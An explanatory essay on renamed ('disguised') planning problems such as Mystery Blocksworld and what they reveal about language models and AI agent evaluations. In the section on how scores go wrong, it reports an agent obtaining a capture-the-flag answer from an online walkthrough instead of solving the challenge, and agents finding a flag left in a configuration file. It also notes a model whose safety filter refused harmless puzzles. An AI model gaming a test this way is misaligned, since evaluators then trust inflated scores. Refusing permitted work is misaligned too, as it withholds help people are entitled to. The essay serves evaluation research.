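# Disguised planning problems and what they can add to evaluations of AI agents

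## Planning problems, disguised domains and agent evaluations

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. A disguised planning problem is one in which a researcher has renamed the objects and actions but kept every rule the same. Planning researchers give such problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the web text used to train a model may include the original problem and its answer. They hoped the new names would show whether a model works out its answer or recalls it.

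The same worry applies to tests of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some of these tests inform decisions about whether a model is safe to release, so a misleading score can cause harm. Whether the people who run them should adopt the planning researchers' methods depends on what those methods measure. An example with three toy blocks shows how the methods work.

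### Three blocks and six moves

A classical planning problem has objects, an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state consists of the facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal is true, with each action's preconditions met when it is taken.

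Researchers write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which a committee drew up for a planning competition in 1998. A PDDL problem usually comes as two files. The domain file lists the kinds of fact, or predicates, and the actions; the task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The committee explained in the language's manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), that the language covers only the "physics" of a domain and deliberately leaves out advice, so the files contain no guidance about which action would be a good idea.

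The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand that can hold one block at a time rearranges blocks on a table. The version in Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, has five predicates (`clear`, `ontable`, `on`, `holding` and `handempty`) and four actions. The action for lifting a block off the table looks like this, with `?x` standing for any block:

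```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (handempty))
               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (clear ?x))))
```

To use `pick-up`, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table and clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards the hand holds the block, and those three conditions are false. `put-down` places the held block on the table, `stack` places it on a clear block, and `unstack` lifts a clear block off another.

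Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six steps, because each of the three blocks has to move once and each move takes a lift and a placement.

| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `unstack c a` | C in the hand; A and B clear on the table |
| 2 | `put-down c` | All three blocks clear on the table; hand empty |
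| 3 | `pick-up b` | B in the hand; A and C clear on the table |
| 4 | `stack b c` | B on C; A clear on the table; hand empty |
| 5 | `pick-up a` | A in the hand; B on C |
| 6 | `stack a b` | A on B, B on C: the goal |

The hard part is choosing the order of the moves. A solver that starts by putting A onto B has to take A off again to move B, and a solver that starts by putting B onto C buries A under both. This problem is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who used it in the 1970s to expose a weakness in the planning programs of the day. Its solution appears in textbooks and lecture notes, so a language model could have memorized it.

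### The same problem under other names

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues disguised Blocksworld in two ways. Their random renaming replaces the names with meaningless strings, so that `pick-up` becomes a jumble of sixteen letters and digits. Their misleading renaming uses real words that do not fit the rules: `pick-up` becomes `attack`, `put-down` becomes `succumb`, `stack` becomes `overcome` and `unstack` becomes `feast`. A clear block is now a `province`, a block on the table a `planet`, an empty hand `harmony` and a held block `pain`; a block that sits on another `craves` it. Here is the first action again:

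```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (harmony) (planet ?x) (province ?x))
  :effect (and (pain ?x) (not (harmony))
               (not (planet ?x)) (not (province ?x))))
```

The goal now reads "a craves b and b craves c". The old plan still reaches it, step for step, in either disguise (the random strings here are short ones, made up for legibility):

| Original | Random renaming | Misleading renaming |
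| --- | --- | --- |
| `unstack c a` | `xh7r c a` | `feast c a` |
| `put-down c` | `bw9k c` | `succumb c` |
| `pick-up b` | `jq4x b` | `attack b` |
| `stack b c` | `tm2v b c` | `overcome b c` |
| `pick-up a` | `jq4x a` | `attack a` |
| `stack a b` | `tm2v a b` | `overcome a b` |

The third step in the right-hand column, `attack b`, requires only that object b is both a province and a planet and that there is harmony. All three conditions hold after `succumb c`. A gentler disguise, re-theming, replaces the original names with ones that fit a different but coherent story, such as a crane and shipping containers instead of a hand and blocks.

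A formal definition makes clear what all disguises have in common. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models, write a problem as P = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I the initial state and G the goal. Each action *a*, once its variables stand for particular objects, has three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts add(*a*) that it makes true and the facts del(*a*) that it makes false. The action is possible in a state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, that is, when *s* contains all the preconditions. It then leads to the state

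γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which is *s* without the deleted facts and with the added ones.

Now let *r* be a renaming that gives every predicate, action and object a new name, never gives two of them the same one, and keeps the arguments in their places. Write *r*(P) for the problem after the change. Two things follow. An action *a* is possible in *s* exactly when *r*(*a*) is possible in *r*(*s*), and the resulting states match:

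*r*(γ(*s*, *a*)) = γ(*r*(*s*), *r*(*a*)).

Renaming therefore preserves the structure of the transition system, the network of states and moves. Applying the equation once per step shows that *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ solves P exactly when *r*(*a*₁), …, *r*(*a*ₙ) solves *r*(P). In the strict sense, a disguise is any renaming of this kind.

The renaming must be one-to-one because giving two predicates the same name can change the problem. Suppose a researcher renamed both `clear` and `ontable` to `planet`. Picking up A would then require only that A be a planet and the hand be empty. A is a planet because it is on the table, so the hand could pull A out from under C. The renamed problem would have different solutions from the original, so a change in a model's score on it would have no clear meaning.

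A classical planner, a program that searches through states systematically, uses names only to check whether two symbols are the same. *PlanBench* therefore treats the original and disguised domains as identical for a standard planner, and *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) lists the same planner scores for both versions. A planner that breaks ties alphabetically might try moves in another order, but the same plans remain available. A language model, however, takes words as input. The name `pick-up` comes with associations from a vast amount of text about hands and objects, while `attack` brings the wrong associations and `jq4x` hardly any.

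Planning researchers use three methods to investigate what a model's score reflects, and disguise is one of them. A disguise changes the names in a problem without changing its solutions. A validator is a program that executes a proposed plan against the rules and accepts any plan that works, including one that nobody had thought of. A generalization split separates tasks that resemble a model's training data from those that differ from it in a stated way, such as size, domain or date.

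### What evaluators ask of agents

Hamin and Edelman wrote *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models. They describe an agent evaluation as a test of whether a model can solve a complex problem by using tools over many rounds of action and feedback. Typical tasks are debugging a program or finding a security flaw. A program usually grades the attempts, because an evaluator may run thousands of them.

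Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), a format used by security researchers, are well suited to automatic grading. The organizer sets up, for example, a small website with a hidden vulnerability and places a secret string, the flag, in a file that only an intruder could read. A solver breaks in, reads the file and submits the string, and the grader checks that it matches. Cybench, a benchmark for AI agents, consists of 40 CTFs from past competitions for human hackers. The grader checks only the flag, so an evaluator has to infer from a correct flag that the agent did the hacking.

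CTFs are often part of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended network or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. Developers and government testers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, who may have access to it and whether to release it. Underestimating a model is usually the worse mistake, because the public may get a dangerous system without protection. But overestimating it may lead to needless restrictions on a useful system, and if evaluators inflated every score to be safe, nobody could act on their results.

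### How a score goes wrong

A score can overestimate or underestimate the ability that the evaluator set out to measure. The usual suspected cause of an overestimate is retrieval, which means recalling or looking up the specific problem or its answer instead of working the answer out. Knowing a general method does not count as retrieval. For example, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp observed that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld tasks by moving every block to the table and then building the goal from scratch. Anyone can learn this method from a textbook and apply it to arrangements that no textbook contains.

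Retrieval becomes possible when test material leaks, which can happen at two different times. Training contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. A model that had memorized the six-step solution to the Sussman anomaly, and could do nothing else with blocks, would get full marks on the original problem. If B started on A instead, with C by itself on the table and the same goal, four steps would suffice: `unstack b a`, `stack b c`, `pick-up a`, `stack a b`. The model would still begin with `unstack c a`, which would fail because C is not on A. On a test made up of famous arrangements, this model would appear able to plan.

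Search-time contamination happens during a test, when an agent finds the answer on the web or in files that someone left in its environment. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for agents that search the web and find material derived from the test they are taking. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes a clear case from Cybench, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded an online walkthrough of a challenge, searched it for the letters that flags begin with, and submitted what it found. The grader recorded a success even though no hacking had taken place. On a test of 40 challenges with one attempt at each, a single flag obtained this way adds 2.5 percentage points to the score.

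Cutting off internet access does not completely stop agents from finding a test's answers. CAISI's staff also discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag that had been left in a configuration file by accident. Using a test newer than the model does not solve the problem either, because an agent with internet access can look up material published after the model was trained.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of leak severity in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. At the mildest level, a search returns links to the benchmark, such as a page that hosts the dataset. At the second, it returns text that contains the question or the passage behind it, but not the answer. At the most severe, it returns a page with both the question and the answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer.

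Underestimates have more mundane causes. Suppose a model correctly answers the three-block problem with "move C to the table, put B on C, then put A on B". A program that expects one named action per line may find no plan in that sentence, and Valmeekam and colleagues count a response as wrong when their software cannot reasonably extract a plan from it. Limits on effort can also lower scores. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its cap of 65,536 reasoning tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes out its working. A run that reaches such a cap before producing a plan scores zero, even if a larger budget would have been enough. Scores are too low when evaluators do poor elicitation, their term for getting a model's best performance through better prompts, more suitable tools, extra attempts or a bigger budget.

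A change in a model's score when problems are disguised can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems under their usual names and 50 under new ones. It may have retrieved the solutions to the other 30, in which case 80 overestimates its ability. Or perhaps the usual names held information that any competent solver would use, including a human expert, and 50 is an underestimate. For someone judging risk, 80 may be the figure that matters however the model reached it, because real targets have their real names. Researchers have defended all three interpretations, and the two scores alone are not enough to decide which is right.

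## The view that success on familiar problems may be retrieval

The argument that a drop in performance under disguise is a sign of retrieval comes mainly from Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University, whose members include Karthik Valmeekam and Kaya Stechly. They argue that changing the names in a problem should not affect a solver that reasons from the stated rules. If a model solves Blocksworld problems under the usual names and fails once the names change, it was probably relying on familiar text.

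Valmeekam and colleagues divide planning into two jobs. The first is knowing what actions are available and what each one does. The second is choosing some of those actions and ordering them so that no step spoils another. They think language models are good at the first job, because the web is full of descriptions of actions, and bad at the second. They suspect many reported successes, such as plans for weddings, involve only the first job and are judged by forgiving readers. A Blocksworld prompt states all the rules, so it tests only the second job.

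The group holds that language models use "approximate retrieval" instead of reasoning, meaning that they put together text resembling plans in the training data without working through what each action would change. This does not require a model to have stored the answer to a particular problem. A program generated the group's test problems, and the number of possible arrangements rises from 13 with three blocks to 501 with five, so a model is unlikely to have seen all the problems word for word. But it may have seen a great many plans that look like the right one.

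### The argument step by step

1. A solver that works out its plans from the stated rules alone does equally well after a renaming, because the rules and the solutions stay the same.
2. Language models do far worse after a renaming.
3. Therefore, language models do not work out their plans from the stated rules alone.
4. The only other thing that could explain their success under the usual names is their training text, in which those names appear alongside plans that work.
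5. Therefore, their success under the usual names is approximate retrieval, and their scores overstate how well they can plan.

Step 3 follows logically from steps 1 and 2, so rejecting it means rejecting one of them. Step 1 is the group's central assumption that reasoning, in Valmeekam and colleagues' words, "should be robust to name change". Step 2 is an empirical claim. Step 4 infers from the names mattering that the model is retrieving, and this needs its own defence because names could matter for other reasons.

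### From a planning competition to PlanBench

Disguised planning problems are older than large language models. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, chaired the committee for the first planning competition, held in Pittsburgh in 1998. He gathered existing benchmark problems and new ones made for the contest, according to *AIPS98 Problems and Domains*, in Colorado State University's Planning Repository. Two of the six domains were "mystery" domains, which were delivery problems with "semantically useless names for objects and operators", according to *AIPS Competitions*, a short history of the early contests. In McDermott's original Mystery domain, vehicles with limited fuel must carry cargo between places.

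McDermott (2000) reported in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* that five planners took part. The disguise tested whether the planners were domain-independent, meaning that they worked from the problem files alone. A planner with special tricks for trucks and packages would have struggled to recognize when to use them.

In an early version of their 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models the same way. They disguised Blocksworld instead of reusing McDermott's domain because they already had Blocksworld scores to compare with. Each disguised problem therefore had an undisguised counterpart of the same underlying difficulty.

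The first results were largely inconclusive because the models solved few of the ordinary problems. Instruct-GPT3, the best of them, solved 41 out of 600, but only 7 when the problems used misleading names. The original GPT-3 dropped from 6 to none. The researchers concluded only that language models "might not be reasoning at an abstract level".

*PlanBench* made disguise a standard part of a public test set. Valmeekam and colleagues built its roughly 26,250 prompts on Blocksworld and on Logistics, a domain in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. The prompts cover eight tasks, such as producing a plan, judging someone else's plan and recovering from an unexpected event. Each domain also comes in both kinds of disguise, and the researchers published code for making new ones. The group usually starts testing a new model with 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks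 and take between 2 and 16 steps to solve. It calls the disguised versions of these problems Mystery Blocksworld.

### GPT-4 and the language models of 2024

The experiments that made the argument famous date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 an ordinary English description of the domain, asked for a plan, and checked it with a validator called VAL. With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems. When the names were replaced with misleading ones it solved 1, and with random ones it solved none.

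Better prompts helped a little. With one worked example, GPT-4 solved 26 problems under misleading names and 12 under random ones. With a chain-of-thought prompt, in which the example spelled out the state before and after every action, it solved 54 of the problems with misleading names, or 9%. The same two prompts made almost no difference under the usual names, where GPT-4 solved 206 and 214. So poor prompting accounts for only a small part of the original drop.

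The English prompts for the two versions differ in style as well as in names. The prompt for ordinary Blocksworld explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the prompt for the misleading version lists the facts that must hold before each action and the facts that change afterwards. The researchers' test with PDDL prompts is a cleaner comparison because the files have the same form in both versions. In that test, GPT-4 solved 106 problems in the ordinary version and 3 in the misleading one, so the names seem to be responsible for most of the drop.

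Two further experiments count against the possibility that GPT-4's plans for the disguised problems were nearly right and failed only because the validator was strict. In one, LPG, a planner that repairs the flaws in a draft until it works, started from GPT-4's plans. Drafts for ordinary Blocksworld cut LPG's search to an average of 8.9 steps, from 15.8 when it started with an empty plan. With drafts for the misleading version it took 16.1 steps, so LPG would have done as well with no draft.

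In the other experiment, GPT-4 could retry 50 problems that it had failed in each version. VAL pointed out the error in each attempt, including exactly which precondition was missing, for up to 15 rounds. With this feedback, GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of the 50 ordinary problems, which were about blocks, but only 5 of the 50 misleading ones, which were worded in terms of provinces and planets.

In ordinary Blocksworld, 39 of 50 human participants produced a valid plan, so the problems are not unreasonably hard for people. Because the participants saw the usual names, the result does not show how well people would do on the disguised version.

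A year later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results for ten language models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best on ordinary Blocksworld, solving 62.6% of the problems. No model reached 5% on the version with misleading names, with or without a worked example. Given the same kind of prompt, Llama solved 166 more ordinary problems than GPT-4 but only 4 more disguised ones. This is perhaps the group's best evidence against the models of that period, because if the newer models had become better at planning in general, some of the improvement should have appeared on the disguised problems too.

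One of the ten, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, has no score on the disguised problems because it refused to answer. Its safety filter rated the request as possibly dangerous content, probably because the vocabulary is full of words such as "attack" and "pain". An evaluator who counted those refusals as failures would have measured the filter rather than the model's ability to plan.

### Giving the model a dictionary

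If GPT-4 fails on disguised problems only because it does not recognize them, telling it what the new names mean should help. Valmeekam and colleagues tried this with a prompt that described the misleading version as before, then explained how to turn it back into blocks, giving the ordinary meaning of every fact and action. They also suggested that the model solve the problem in terms of blocks and reminded it to translate the answer back.

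Language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, and GPT-4 could solve about 35% of the problems under the usual names. The researchers reasoned that a model able to combine these two skills should close most of the gap when given the dictionary. If GPT-4 can only produce text that resembles familiar plans, the dictionary should help little, because the question and the required answer are still in unfamiliar words. With the dictionary, GPT-4 scored 10%, closing between a fifth and just over a quarter of the gap, depending on whether the comparison uses its scores with or without a worked example.

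Most of the drop in GPT-4's score remains even when the dictionary restores the information the names gave about the rules, which suggests that the disguise did more than withhold information. GPT-4 scored almost as well without the dictionary, at 9% with the chain-of-thought prompt.

But the test does not show that GPT-4's ordinary successes were retrieved. The model has to translate the problem, solve it and translate the solution back, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the plan. If a simple program did both translations perfectly, GPT-4 would be solving ordinary Blocksworld and would score about 35%. The experiment shows that GPT-4 was bad at combining the three stages. This is a weakness in a planner, and it fits the group's view that the model does not reason in steps, but a model could have this weakness without having memorized anything.

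### A model that answered in the wrong vocabulary

It is hard to know what GPT-4 had seen in training. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) had more control in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* because they trained their own planner. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 problems and their solutions from each of eight planning domains, all written in English.

They then tested it on 200 new problems per domain. When the plans were about as long as those in training, the model found a valid plan for 98.5% to 100% of the problems, depending on the domain. It scored 0% on disguised versions of Blocksworld and Logistics. None of its plans for these could be executed, because each had a step whose preconditions were not met.

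Given a disguised problem about attacking and feasting, the model tended to answer with actions from ordinary Blocksworld that the prompt had not mentioned, such as putting down a block. It did this even when the prompt included the first step of the disguised plan as a hint. The sequence of actions would often have solved some ordinary Blocksworld problem, but the blocks did not match the objects in the disguised problem. Some plans referred to an "object 1" that did not exist in either version.

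Huang and colleagues mention the optimistic interpretation that the model may have noticed that the disguised domain was Blocksworld. If so, it could not use this knowledge, and they conclude that such models are highly sensitive to the vocabulary of their training data. They also tried several ways of improving the training, including shuffling the sentences in each problem, adding step-by-step working, showing the model corrected mistakes and using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good plans. Reinforcement learning raised the share of valid plans from 0% to 12.5% in two new domains with ordinary names. No combination they tried produced a valid plan in the disguised domain, even when the model had five attempts at each problem.

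This is a very clear case of dependence on familiar words. It also exposes a weakness in step 4 of the argument, which allows only two options, reasoning from the rules and retrieval. The test problems were not in the training set, so the model was not simply reciting stored answers. It had learned something that worked on new Blocksworld problems as long as they used Blocksworld's words. One can call this approximate retrieval, as Kambhampati's group probably would, but it is a different fault from having memorized the test. The difference matters to an evaluator because this model's score held up on fresh problems of the same kind, which a memorized score would not have done.

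### What o1 changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released two early versions of o1, a model that produces a long private chain of reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues tested both within about a week. They call models like o1 large reasoning models, to distinguish them from ordinary language models.

They worried that o1 might have seen Mystery Blocksworld in training, since the misleading names had been public for some time, so they also made a new disguise from random strings. The table combines their results with a few from a fuller study soon afterwards, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). It gives the share of the 600 problems solved without a worked example and the average time per problem. Fast Downward is a classical planner that works on any domain.

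| System | Usual names | Misleading names | Fresh random names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 97.8% (40 seconds) | 52.8% (83 seconds) | 37.3% (111 seconds) |
| o1-mini | 56.6% (11 seconds) | 19.1% (36 seconds) | 3.5% (55 seconds) |
| Fast Downward | 100% (under 0.3 seconds) | 100% (under 0.3 seconds) | 100% (under 0.3 seconds) |

The further drop with random names is weak evidence of contamination, because the researchers changed the prompt format at the same time and meaningless strings may simply be harder to keep track of than real words. The 37.3% success rate is more informative, because it means o1-preview solved 224 problems whose names had never appeared on any web page, and earlier models had solved practically none like them. Perhaps o1-preview recognized Blocksworld behind the strings and translated it back in its private reasoning. If so, it did this without a dictionary,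 while GPT-4 had mostly failed even when given one. o1-preview also solved many disguised problems in Logistics, 52% under random names compared with 94% under the usual ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues still describe earlier language models as approximate retrievers, but they write that o1 "seems to have been trained to be an approximate reasoner" and credit it with the first real progress on disguised domains. They kept their wider doubts. The o1-preview model solved only 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems that used the usual names and needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it correctly identified 27% as impossible under the usual names and 16% under random ones. It also wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible when the names were random, but none under the usual names.

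The o1 results cast doubt on step 1, the assumption that a solver working from the rules does equally well after a renaming. Applied strictly, the argument would count o1-preview as a retriever, because its success rate fell by 45 percentage points after the renaming. Yet it solved hundreds of renamed problems whose wording could not have led it to a known plan. If it did so by reasoning, then a solver can reason and still do worse when the names change.

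Fast Downward doesn't make mistakes, so names make no difference to it, but a solver that makes occasional mistakes may make more of them when the names are unhelpful. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the solver has the same independent chance of getting each one right. To solve 97.8% of such problems, it must get each step right 99.8% of the time, and to solve 52.8%, about 93.8% of the time. A modest loss of reliability at each step is therefore enough to produce the whole drop. But for GPT-4 to fall from 210 solved problems to 1 on the same assumptions, its reliability per step would have had to fall from 90% to about 53%, which looks much more like a solver that has lost what it was relying on.

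Two other observations fit the idea that disguised problems required more reasoning from o1-preview. It took more than twice as long on them, and Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the version they tested seemed to have a limit on how much it could reason per problem, which may have lowered its scores. They did not test whether raising the limit would have narrowed the gap. Until someone does that for a given model, a drop of this size is compatible both with the model retrieving its answers to half the problems and with it retrieving none.

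## The view that a disguise removes useful information as well as memories

A name like `pick-up` suggests what kind of situation this is, which facts are likely to matter and what usually goes wrong. PDDL leaves out advice, but people who write problem files choose names that make sense, and those names supply some. Kambhampati's group assumes that a solver that reasons from the rules has no use for the names, but using the advice they contain is part of competence.

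On this view, a drop in performance can have at least four causes, and several may act at once. One involves tokenization, in which software splits text into the fragments that a language model processes.

| Cause | How it lowers the score | What would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost memories | The solver no longer recognizes a problem whose answer it has seen | The score falls even when the new names make sense |
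| Lost meaning | The names no longer suggest how things behave or which actions help | Meaningless names lower the score, but sensible new ones do not |
| Heavier load | The solver has to keep track of what each strange symbol stands for, and slips more often | More time or a larger reasoning budget shrinks the drop |
| Odd tokenization | Strange strings break into fragments that the model has rarely seen together | Cutting the text up differently shrinks the drop |

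### People and the monster problems

People also find some puzzles much harder when they are retold as a different story. In the 1970s the psychologists John Hayes and Herbert Simon studied this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three disks of different sizes on three pegs. The solver moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Hayes and Simon wrote stories with the same 27 possible states and the same moves between them. Psychologists call such problems isomorphs.

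In their stories, three monsters of different sizes hold three globes of different sizes, and each monster should end up with a globe of its own size. In Monster Move, the monsters pass the globes around. In Monster Change, they keep their globes and change the sizes. The rules, which Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) list in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, match those of the Tower of Hanoi one for one:

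| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move one disk at a time | Pass one globe at a time | Change one globe at a time |
| Only the smallest disk on a peg can move | A monster with two globes can pass on only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change |
| A disk cannot go to a peg that has a smaller disk | A globe cannot go to a monster that has a larger globe | A globe cannot change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

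People took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of versions in 1985, and the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with disks and pegs. People needed under 2 minutes for the disks, about 14 minutes for Monster Move and about half an hour for Monster Change. Some of them may already have known the Tower of Hanoi, but the monster stories were new, so memory is unlikely to explain why one took twice as long as the other.

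The researchers think the stories differ in difficulty because they put different loads on working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about. Before each move, a person has to check that it is legal. In Monster Move this means comparing two globes, which is quick if one monster holds both and slower if two monsters do. In Monster Change, the person must first imagine the globe at its new size and then compare. When the 1985 team briefly showed people single moves and asked whether they were legal, people took longer to answer the more things they had to picture.

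These delays were too short to explain a difference of many minutes. A bigger cause was that people could not plan ahead. They spent most of their time on slow exploratory moves that left them as far from the goal as when they started. After enough practice with the rules, they moved quickly to the solution, taking about a minute in every version. Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model of this process with a working memory of about five items. At first, remembering a single rule of Monster Change takes up four or five of those places, compared with three or four for Monster Move, which leaves little room for planning even two moves.

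Better tools can reduce the load. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people who could directly manipulate the Monster Change problem solved it in half the time taken by those using paper and pencil.

These experiments are evidence against the assumption that a reasoning solver does equally well under any names. The participants were reasoning, and the story still made a large difference. The monster stories are coherent in their way, so even a coherent new story can hurt performance. But we can't use these results to predict how large a drop to expect from a language model, which isn't limited to holding five items in memory and which researchers usually score on success instead of speed. The closest parallel to the participants' situation is a model that reaches a cap on its reasoning.

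### Renaming Blocksworld by degrees

If names carry information, removing them a few at a time should lower a model's score gradually. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tried this in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, using 40 Blocksworld problems and Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. They replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the predicate and action names with meaningless ones across five versions of each problem. The rules and the shortest plans stayed the same, and a validator executed every plan.

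With all the usual names in place, the model solved 27 of the 40 problems, or 67.5%. As fewer of the original names were kept, its success rate fell to 62.5%, 47.5% and 37.5%, and it was 40.0% when none were left. The model attempted every problem at every level. It produced more malformed actions, which do not count as actions in the domain, and more inapplicable actions, whose preconditions are not met.

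Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the model's difficulty in interpreting the vocabulary. Their design rules out a harder problem structure as the cause, but it does not rule out lost memories, because each replaced name also makes the problem look less like the Blocksworld texts in the training data. The gradual decline is slight evidence against the lost-memories explanation. Blocksworld has nine names, so a model should still recognize it easily when seven of them remain. If only recognition mattered, we might expect the score to hold steady at first and then collapse.

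With only 40 problems, though, the shape of the decline is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 52% to 80% with the usual names and from 26% to 55% with none of them. The same researchers also ran a test with separate sets of 40 ordinary and 40 disguised problems. Qwen 2.5-72B did slightly better on the disguised set, at 35% compared with 30%, while the smaller Qwen 2.5-14B fell from 40% to zero. The researchers have no explanation for the larger model's result. The test that renames the same problems is more trustworthy, because neither version can contain easier problems by chance.

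### A new story compared with no story

Re-theming hides the original wording without removing the meaning. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) compared it with meaningless names in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*. They asked a language model to write a Python program that could solve any task in a domain, however large, rather than a plan for each problem.

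The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, first described the domain in words and wrote out a strategy. It then tested the strategy by following it on six small tasks. A validator checked the resulting plans and reported mistakes. Finally, the model turned the strategy into a program and used the same six tasks to find and fix errors in it. The researchers ran the finished program on other tasks, most of them much larger.

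They did this for seven domains in three versions: the usual names, a new story they made up, and numbered names such as `action_1`, which are as uninformative as random strings. In the new story for Ferry, a squirrel carries nuts between trees instead of a ferry carrying cars between locations. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs, with the best run in brackets.

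| Domain | New story | Usual names | Re-themed | Numbered names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | Seedlings instead of newspapers | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Ferry | A squirrel moving nuts | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 1 (2) |
| Gripper | A boat moving chests, instead of a robot moving balls | 100 (100) | 67 (100) | 33 (100) |
| Heavy | Scheduling tasks by difficulty, instead of stacking objects by weight | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 0 (0) |
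| Hiking | Coloured squares instead of a landscape | 33 (100) | 100 (100) | 67 (100) |
| Miconic | Machines with several modes, instead of lifts | 68 (100) | 67 (100) | 33 (100) |
| Spanner | A squirrel collecting nuts for its babies, instead of a worker collecting spanners | 33 (100) | 0 (0) | 12 (35) |
| Average | | 76 (100) | 76 (86) | 35 (62) |

On average, re-theming did not lower performance, while numbered names lowered it by 41 percentage points. Spanner, in which the solver can only move forwards and so must collect every tool on the way, was the only domain where GPT-4o wrote a working program under the usual names but never under the re-themed ones. Even there, the difference was one successful run out of three.

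Heavy is a good example of how a name can help the solver. The task is to stack objects in a box with the heaviest at the bottom, and the task file lists which object is heavier than which. The successful programs for the original version sort the objects by weight. The word "heavier" suggests sorting, and so does a word for "more difficult". When the predicate's name was just a numbered label, GPT-4o would have had to notice from the listed facts that they put the objects in order, and it never wrote a program that worked.

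Names can also matter to the finished program. In the original Miconic domain, lifts carry passengers between floors in several buildings, and a floor has a name like `f1-b0`, for floor 1 of building 0. GPT-4o's successful programs read the building from the floor's name. This shortcut is a sensible use of the available information, but the programs would fail if someone renamed the floors, even though the same plans would still work.

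Comparing the two disguises is more informative than using either one alone. Suppose GPT-4o had memorized a Ferry program that it could recall only when it saw words like "ferry" and "car". Both disguises would hide those words, so both should lower its score. With only the numbered-name result, a drop could reflect either lost memories or lost meaning. But if the score holds up under re-theming, memory of particular words cannot explain much of the drop with numbered names. The remaining explanations are lost meaning and the difficulty of telling `predicate_3` from `predicate_4`. Odd tokenization probably matters little here, because the numbered names consist of ordinary words and digits.

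There are two reasons to be cautious about the equal averages. First, each version was run only three times, and scores in individual domains changed a lot. Re-theming raised the score in Hiking from 33% to 100% and lowered it in Gripper from 100% to 67%. Second, a new story can leave the type of problem recognizable. A squirrel that carries one nut at a time is a lot like a ferry that carries one car at a time, so GPT-4o may have drawn on transport problems it had seen before, though that would be different from recalling the answer to this one.

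### Linguistics puzzles in a new spelling

A disguise is a fair test only if the problem stays solvable. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere checked this unusually thoroughly for the test set described in *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives some phrases in a language with their translations, and the contestant has to work out the grammar and translate new phrases. Contestants don't need to know the language, but a model that knows Welsh, for example, can solve a Welsh problem without working out the grammar.

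To prevent this, the researchers systematically swapped letters in each language. Careless swaps could ruin a puzzle by making the pattern that the contestant should find much harder to see. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*, with two further forms for other vowels, so the swaps have to keep the vowels in their pairs. Specialists wrote separate rules for each problem, stating which swaps were allowed, and the team produced up to six disguised versions of each.

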